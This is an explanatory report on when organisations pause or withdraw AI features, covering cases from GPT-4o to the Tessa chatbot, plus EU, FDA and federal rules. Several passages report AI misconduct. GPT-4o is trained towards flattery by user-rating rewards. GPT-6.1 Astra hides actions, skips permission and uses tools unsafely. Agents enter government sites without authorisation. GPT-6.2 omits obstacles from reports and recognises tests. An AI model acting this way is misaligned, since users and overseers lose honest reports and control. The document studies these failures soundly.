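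Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

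Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had the old code, so they started running Power Peg too.

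In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped new orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for doing so. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The engineers also rolled back to a version that nobody had recently tested, on servers they had not compared with one another.

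### Criteria for return

The conditions for returning a feature to service are best set when the pause begins, before pressure builds to switch it back on. Four conditions are reasonable for most features.

**The team has found the cause.** Ideally, it can make the fault appear and disappear at will. A recovery alone is poor evidence that the cause has been found. In the November outage, Cloudflare's network kept recovering and failing again because the system produced a new file every few minutes and only some of the files were good. Engineers at first suspected an attack. The team should also look for related faults. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when it traded on test data by mistake, but it fixed only that problem and did not review its wider protection against erroneous orders.

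Before returning the feature to service, the team should test the repair on failed cases that were kept out of the repair work. Otherwise, the repair may fix only the examples the team has seen. If the team has 200 failed cases, it could use 150 to develop the repair and 50 to test it. Even if the repair passes all 50, it could still fail on up to about 6% of such cases. The team also has to rerun ordinary cases through both the old and repaired versions, because a repair can cause new errors.

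**The feature returns in stages.** Cloudflare now releases some changes to its free customers first and to its most critical services more slowly. A hospital can't treat some patients as less important, so it should start where staff have time to check every output. The hospital also needs to prepare for a surge in demand when the feature returns. After Cloudflare restored the good file in November, a backlog of login attempts made its customer dashboard hard to reach for most of an hour.

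**Monitoring is tighter than before.** A hospital could set alarms at two sigma instead of three, check more cases by hand and keep the previous version ready. Each stage should last until enough confirmed outcomes have arrived, not for a fixed number of days. If outcomes take 30 days to confirm, a two-week stage will end before any are known.

If the team can't find the cause, it may still be able to bring back the feature for only the cases that the fault never affected. Otherwise, it should set a date for deciding whether to withdraw the feature, so that staff can plan for a permanent fallback.

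## What has led to withdrawals in practice

In most public cases, a company or agency stopped an AI feature because users, researchers or journalists complained, rather than because a measurement crossed a limit set in advance. Two of the features below worked as designed, but people objected to what the features made possible.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, although the update had done well on most of the company's checks. Developers had tested several changes separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. They then combined the changes in one model, and OpenAI believes each may have contributed to the sycophancy.

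One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model during reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total score, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

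Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and it launched the update.

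The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A model trained to please raters will do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' impressions were vaguer but independent of that feedback.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. This reduced much of the harm quickly because it didn't require replacing the model. On Monday they began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid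 new faults.

The sycophantic model was therefore in general use for about four days, the last two with the changed prompt. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement after the rollback, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Many of them had no reason to suspect the model had changed, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

OpenAI responded quickly once it recognised the problem, and the old version was ready to take over. The more serious mistake was launching the update. A rule that required staff to work out what was bothering the testers before release might have delayed it by a few days and prevented the incident.

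### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Until then, the tests that could block a release had dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

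In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, 2026), it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

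The decision is consistent with the promise, but the promise may not have caused it, because OpenAI had other strong reasons to be cautious. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

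The case also doesn't test the hardest part of OpenAI's promise, which is to block a launch when experienced testers are uneasy about a model with excellent scores. In 2025, the measurements looked good and only the testers' impressions suggested a problem. In 2026, researchers had concerns, but these were not the only evidence of a problem because the model also did badly on tests of its behaviour.

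OpenAI moved on to later models rather than release a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra. The safety report for the next release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people want, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work.

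That omission resembles the dishonesty that helped to keep GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The problem may have been milder in the newer model, but OpenAI evidently doesn't block every model that gets worse in some way. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that test results will therefore probably become more misleading over time, so a model may get worse while its scores stay similar. If so, keeping a promise to block launches over bad behaviour will depend more on evidence from outside the standard tests, including the kind of impression that OpenAI overruled in 2025.

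### Apple's news summaries

In October 2024, Apple introduced an optional feature on its latest iPhones that used AI to condense several notifications from an app into a line or two. Summaries of news alerts appeared beside the publisher's logo, so readers could easily mistake Apple's errors for the publisher's.

The BBC complained to Apple in December after an AI-generated summary of its news falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer when AI had written a summary. Press groups said this was not enough. Journalists and social media users had also found errors in summaries of stories from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

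In mid-January 2025, Apple switched off AI summaries for news and entertainment apps, so readers saw the publishers' own headlines again. Other apps kept their summaries, now in italics to set them apart from ordinary notifications. Apple called the summaries "temporarily unavailable" and said improvements would come in a future software update, but its statement gave no date and no accuracy level the feature would have to reach.

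Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No current summariser can meet that standard, and Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that firms had no systematic way to guarantee it without human oversight. A measurable limit would have been more useful. For example, if Apple had set a limit of one seriously false summary in 1,000, it would have needed to check about 3,000 random summaries and find no seriously false ones to be 95% confident of meeting that limit.

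The news summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users could choose whether to turn them on for news apps, and Apple warned that a summary might change the meaning of a headline. The choice is an improvement, because people who keep ordinary headlines avoid the errors. The warning, like any general disclaimer, helps less. Without error rates from before and after the suspension, nobody outside Apple can tell how much of the improvement came from better summaries.

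### Google's answers about liver tests

Google released AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, across the United States in May 2024. In January 2026, an investigation by The Guardian found that the summaries gave misleading "normal" ranges for liver blood tests. Someone with serious liver disease could have relied on those ranges, concluded that their result was healthy and skipped a follow-up appointment.

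Google removed the summaries for some of these searches within about ten days, so people who typed the same questions then saw ordinary links. This was a much narrower step than a pause, and The Guardian found that slightly different wordings could still produce a summary. To prevent that, Google would have to recognise the topic however someone worded the question.

Google said it did not comment on individual removals, and it announced no conditions for bringing the summaries back. It also defended many of the answers the newspaper had criticised. Without a published standard, it is hard to tell whether Google thought the liver summaries were dangerous or only wanted to end the controversy.

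### The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Researchers had designed it to guide people through an eating disorder prevention programme using prewritten answers. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk, those who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

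Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later added a generative AI component that could write new answers. The trial had not tested this version. Cass said its contract allowed the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it. If NEDA was right, the charity was relying on evidence about an earlier version of the product.

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, and published its replies on Instagram. It had advised her to count calories, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and lose one to two pounds a week. Such advice is common in weight-loss programmes but can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took Tessa offline the next day "until further notice".

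NEDA had no good fallback when it removed Tessa. It had already told the staff of its telephone and online helpline that the service would close at the start of June. Although NEDA denied that Tessa was a replacement for the helpline, visitors lost both within days of each other. NEDA was still right to remove a chatbot that could make its users' illness worse, but visitors would have lost much less if it had kept the helpline open until Tessa had proved reliable.

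### New York City's business chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in October 2023, stayed online for nearly two years after The Markup reported its errors in March 2024. The bot said that employers could take workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

Eric Adams, then the mayor, acknowledged that some answers were wrong but defended keeping the chatbot online while the city improved it. A business owner who follows bad legal advice may be fined, and the people who lose tips or housing never agreed to take part in the pilot. A pilot needs users to reveal its faults, but the city could have run this one with its own advisers, who would have checked each answer before passing it on.

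The same rules were already on the city's website, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain the delay in withdrawing the chatbot. The city didn't act on a new test of accuracy, and the chatbot might have stayed online longer if the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had not been looking for savings.

### When the objection is not about errors

In July 2026, companies pulled two AI features that had drawn complaints about consent and misuse. One was a Meta tool that let Instagram users ask its AI to create images inspired by public accounts. Meta said that people could control whether others used their public photos in this way, but many users doubted that they had knowingly agreed. Lacsina's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* reports that Meta removed the tool less than a week after its launch. Meta called this a pause to allow more time to refine the feature,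 but did not say whether it would return.

On 31 July, Google rolled back a tool that let people generate AI visualisations on top of satellite images in Google Earth (AFP, *Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, 2026). Researchers and specialists in open-source intelligence, who use public material such as satellite photographs to investigate events, had warned that the tool could spread disinformation.

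Monitoring for errors would not have caught either problem. A more accurate model would produce a more convincing fake satellite image, and an excellent portrait can still use someone's photographs against their wishes. Developers should deal with such objections before launch by asking the people whose photographs or work the feature will affect. After launch, the number of complaints about consent or confirmed cases of misuse could serve as a trigger for pausing or withdrawing the feature.

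### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices have a more systematic public record because US manufacturers report many recalls to the FDA. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by a delay or loss of function.

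A recall does not always remove a device from use, because the manufacturer may be able to correct it with a software update or new instructions. The fault may also have nothing to do with AI, since the study's count can include a recall for a mechanical fault in a scanner that contains an AI feature. The figure of 182 is therefore too high as a count of failed AI models, though it leaves out any faults that manufacturers fixed without a recall.

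About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, partly because many of the devices were new and had not had time for a later recall. Suppose 100 devices have been on sale for five years and another 100 for one year, and each has a 10% chance of a recall every year. The older group would have about 50 recalls, 10 of them in the first year, and the newer group would have about 10, all in the first year. A third of all recalls would then fall in the first year, even though the risk never changed. A fairer comparison would follow every device for the same length of time.

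The recalled devices often lacked published clinical testing. Lee and colleagues suggest that weak testing before release may contribute to early recalls, which is plausible, though the comparison can't establish the cause. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors may lead these companies to release products too early, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but they may also sell more devices and have better systems for finding faults. A company may have no recalls because its product is excellent or because hardly anyone uses it.

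### Complaints and preset triggers

None of the seven released consumer and public features described above is known to have been stopped because of a preset trigger. GPT-4o came closest, because OpenAI's staff were watching internal signals as well as user feedback. But the company says it judged that the model fell short of expectations, not that the model crossed a set limit. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached users, and OpenAI has not published a score that would have allowed its release. In medicine, nurses' complaints led to the pause at the University of Michigan.

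A rule to pause a feature after a single severe error could have worked sooner in some cases. If New York had agreed to pause its chatbot after any confirmed advice to break the law, the bot would have gone offline in March 2024. The same kind of rule would be much harder to apply to Apple's summaries. If a company sends 10 million summaries a day and one in a million contains a serious falsehood, the rule would call for a pause about ten times a day. A feature used on that scale needs a limit on the rate of serious errors, measured on random samples, and perhaps a separate rule for the few kinds of error that no one should tolerate.

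The public record probably understates how often triggers lead companies to stop a feature. If software detects a fault during a canary release and restores the old version within minutes, few users notice and the company has little reason to announce it. The cases above include no such rollbacks. Suppose companies stop features 100 times in a year, 80 times because of triggers and 20 because of complaints, and the public hears about 2 of the first group and 10 of the second. Triggers would cause 80% of all stops but only 17% of the publicly known ones.

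The record also omits features that should have been stopped but weren't, unless someone outside the organisation tested them. New York's chatbot is in the record because journalists asked it questions and checked the answers against the law. A similar bot in a smaller city might give equally bad advice for years without anyone reporting it. Companies could make the record more useful by publishing how many rollbacks they carry out, what prompted each one and how long the faulty version was in use.

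### The cases compared

| Feature | Launch | Who raised the alarm | Decision | What replaced it | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Some testers before launch, then users and OpenAI's staff | Prompt change on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | The previous version | None for this update; OpenAI worked on new fixes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | OpenAI's researchers, during testing | Held back in September 2026 | Existing models, then GPT-6.2 Astra | None; OpenAI moved on to later models |
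| Apple's news summaries | October 2024 | The BBC in December 2024, then other media and press groups | Suspended in January 2025 | Publishers' own headlines | Unspecified improvements; back in September 2025 as a choice, with a warning |
| AI Overviews on liver tests | May 2024 for AI Overviews in the US | The Guardian, January 2026 | Removed for some searches in January 2026 | Ordinary search results | None announced |
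| Tessa | 2022 | A campaigner who tried it, May 2023 | Taken offline the next day | Nothing equivalent; the helpline was closing too | "Until further notice" |
| New York's MyCity chatbot | October 2023 | The Markup, March 2024 | Closed in February 2026 to save money | The city's website | None |
| Instagram image tool | July 2026 | Users and privacy advocates | Removed in less than a week | Nothing | Meta had not decided whether to bring it back |
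| Google Earth visualisations | July 2026 | Researchers and intelligence specialists | Rolled back after a day | Satellite images without the AI tool | Unclear |

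## When the law requires a stop

Most of the stops described so far were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, US medical device law and a White House memorandum to federal agencies can each require a stop. All three set conditions for acting but rarely give numerical thresholds.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices and AI used in hiring or credit decisions. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

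*Article 14* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse any output and can bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

*Article 20*, *Article 26* and Article 73 set out who has to act when something goes wrong.

| Duty | Who acts | Condition | How fast |
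|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system (Article 20) | Provider | It has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act | Immediately |
| Suspend use (Article 26) | Deployer | It has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed | It must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay; the suspension has no deadline of its own |
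| Report a serious incident (Article 73) | Provider | The system caused, or probably caused, serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

The Act takes its definition of "risk" from product safety law, where the word means possible harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. Article 26 makes no exception for a deployer whose fallback is worse than the faulty system. A hospital could argue that a model that still outperforms its fallback poses an acceptable risk, but the hospital would be relying on its own reading of the law.

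Providers and deployers that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure is the limit. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face no fine. The Act's list of finable breaches does not include Article 73, so the penalty for failing to report an incident depends mostly on national law.

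Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release under a written plan. Providers must report serious incidents to the national authority, which has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. If a deployer discovers the incident and the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer must report it instead.

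Article 73 also affects rollbacks. During an investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as examples. The provider does not have to wait for permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent rollback for long. Switching the system off and keeping a complete copy of the faulty version is safer, because it stops the harm and preserves the evidence.

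### What applies before the new dates

The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Articles 14, 20 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk was postponed, so it is unclear who must report in the meantime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written in the summer, notes that the Commission had not yet published its final guidance on incidents and that several countries had not yet appointed authorities.

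Older laws fill part of the gap. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall a device that does not conform to it, and to report serious incidents.

Some systems may never come under the new duties. If a provider sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Thoroughly retraining an old model could bring it under the whole Act, while slightly adjusting its threshold probably would not, so providers have an incentive to avoid retraining even if it would be better for patients.

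### Recalls and corrections in the United States

The maker of a medical device usually starts a recall itself, and the FDA supervises it. Under the agency's rules on corrections and removals, a maker that changes or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this within 10 working days of starting. The FDA then classifies the recall by the likely harm. In a Class I recall, the most serious, there is a "reasonable probability" that the device will cause death or serious harm.

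If a maker does not act, the FDA can order it to stop distributing such a device and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The agency can also seek civil fines, or ask a court to seize the devices or issue an injunction.

### Updates agreed in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA review before significantly changing a device. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The maker can then release updates covered by the plan without another review.

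For example, the maker of a brain-bleed detector might get approval for a plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan might require each new version to reach at least 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity on an agreed test. These thresholds are binding because they are in the approved plan, even though Congress didn't set them. If a retrained version reaches only 89% sensitivity, the maker can't release it under the plan.

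The law on these plans does not mention going back to an earlier version. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, the maker of a device that reached the market through clearance, the most common route, needs no new clearance for a change made solely to return the device to its most recently cleared specification. A rollback to the cleared version should therefore usually be allowed. It is less clear whether the maker may return to an intermediate version released under the plan, so it should write rollbacks into the plan from the start. A rollback that reduces a risk to health may also count as a correction, which the maker would have to report.

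The FDA has encouraged makers to monitor AI devices in use but has been slow to set general requirements. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers describe their monitoring plans when they apply for authorisation. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including what should trigger a response when performance falls, but imposed no new duties.

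### Federal agencies' own AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president. The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

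Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document minimum practices for this kind of AI. These include testing before release, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

This condition concerns the agency's practices more than the model's accuracy. An agency could meet it with a poor model if the paperwork were complete, but would have to stop using even a good model that had no impact assessment. The memorandum separately requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but lets agencies decide what level is appropriate.

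An agency can keep a non-compliant feature running only as a pilot of limited size and duration, or under a waiver from its chief AI officer. The officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary.

The memorandum sets no fines and gives the public no right to enforce it. It also doesn't require agencies to announce which features they have shut down, so the published waivers and yearly inventories of AI uses show only indirectly how agencies met the deadline. If a high-impact feature stayed in use after April 2026 without a waiver or pilot status, the agency was in effect treating it as compliant, which is weak evidence that the feature works well.

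### A triage model after a scanner upgrade

Suppose a hospital buys a model that moves scans with a suspected brain bleed to the front of the radiologists' queue. The maker reports a sensitivity of 92%. After a scanner upgrade, the hospital audits 50 scans with confirmed bleeds and finds that the model flagged only 41 of them, or 82%. If the true sensitivity were still 92%, a result this bad would have less than a 2% chance, so the hospital has good reason to think the model has become worse.

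The duties depend on where the hospital is and when this happens.

| Situation | What the hospital must do | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, now | Report incidents as national law requires | Investigate and correct the device; report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health |
| EU, once the AI Act's duties cover the model | Tell the maker and the authority, suspend use and keep the logs for at least six months | Also correct, withdraw, disable or recall the model immediately, and tell the other hospitals that use it |
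| United States | Report a death to the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker, within 10 working days | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, and corrections that reduce a health risk within 10 working days |
| US federal hospital | Also discontinue the model if it no longer meets the minimum practices | The same as for other US hospitals |

A federal hospital would probably have to treat the model as high-impact. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists patient diagnosis and risk assessment among the health uses the memorandum covers. The hospital could argue that the model only reorders a queue and is not a principal basis for any decision, but it would have to do so in writing.

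Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to suspend a system when it may present a risk even though they are following its instructions. The hospital upgraded the scanner software itself. If the instructions don't cover the new software, the hospital is no longer following them, and the duty to suspend may not apply. But the same article requires deployers to follow the instructions and to make sure that any input data they control suit the system's purpose. The hospital is therefore not allowed to keep feeding the new images to the model as before, whether or not the duty to suspend applies.

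Under the AI Act, a failure must lead to harm to be a serious incident, so nine missed bleeds do not automatically qualify. The harm can be indirect. For instance, a patient whose scan waited two hours in the queue might suffer brain damage that earlier treatment would probably have prevented. The draft guidance includes such indirect harm and gives the example of a doctor who misses a condition after an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk.

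For medical devices, however, the Act limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The maker would report the brain damage under the Medical Device Regulation, which also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm, so the maker might have to report the missed bleeds even if every patient recovered.

Whatever the law requires, the hospital should switch the model off for scans from the upgraded machine as soon as it sees the audit. Radiologists can read those scans in the usual order. The model may need only a new threshold, but the maker should test that on images from the new software before the hospital switches the model back on.

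### Should the law set a number?

In its draft guidance, the European Commission lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, but does not say how large a significant drop is. It also acknowledges that the Act has no threshold for a "serious" disruption of critical infrastructure. For property, damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious. An official could use that figure to tell whether damage to a scanner was too small to count, but would have no figure for judging a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 82%.

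The draft sets an indirect threshold for accuracy by counting a failure to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation as a malfunction. A sensitivity of 82% would be a malfunction if the provider had stated 92%, but not if it had stated 80%. This gives providers a reason to state lower figures, although a low figure may put buyers off.

If the law set a fixed number, everyone would know in advance when to act and would have less to argue about in a crisis. Competing makers would also face the same rule, and an authority could prove a breach more easily. The law already uses numbers where people agree on how to measure something, as with the speed limit for automated lane-keeping.

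Sensitivity is harder to measure than speed. The measured sensitivity of the first Epic sepsis model depended heavily on which predictions researchers counted. Small samples also make results unreliable. Suppose the law required a sensitivity of at least 85% and hospitals checked it on 50 bleeds. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail about one check in eight, while one with a true sensitivity of 82% would pass about 30% of the time. A maker could meet the requirement by flagging far more healthy patients, and a limit that is demanding today may be too lax once models improve.

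A single legal limit for all AI features, or even all medical ones, would therefore be a mistake. It would be better to require each maker to set its own limits before release, and to state the measure, the time period and the minimum sample. Change control plans already do something similar for updates. The Medical Device Regulation also requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents, using a method they chose in advance.

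The AI Act's monitoring plans could include the level of performance at which the provider will suspend a system. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, and could add a space for this limit. Providers would be tempted to choose lenient limits, so authorities would need to review them, and hospitals should be able to see the limits before buying a system.
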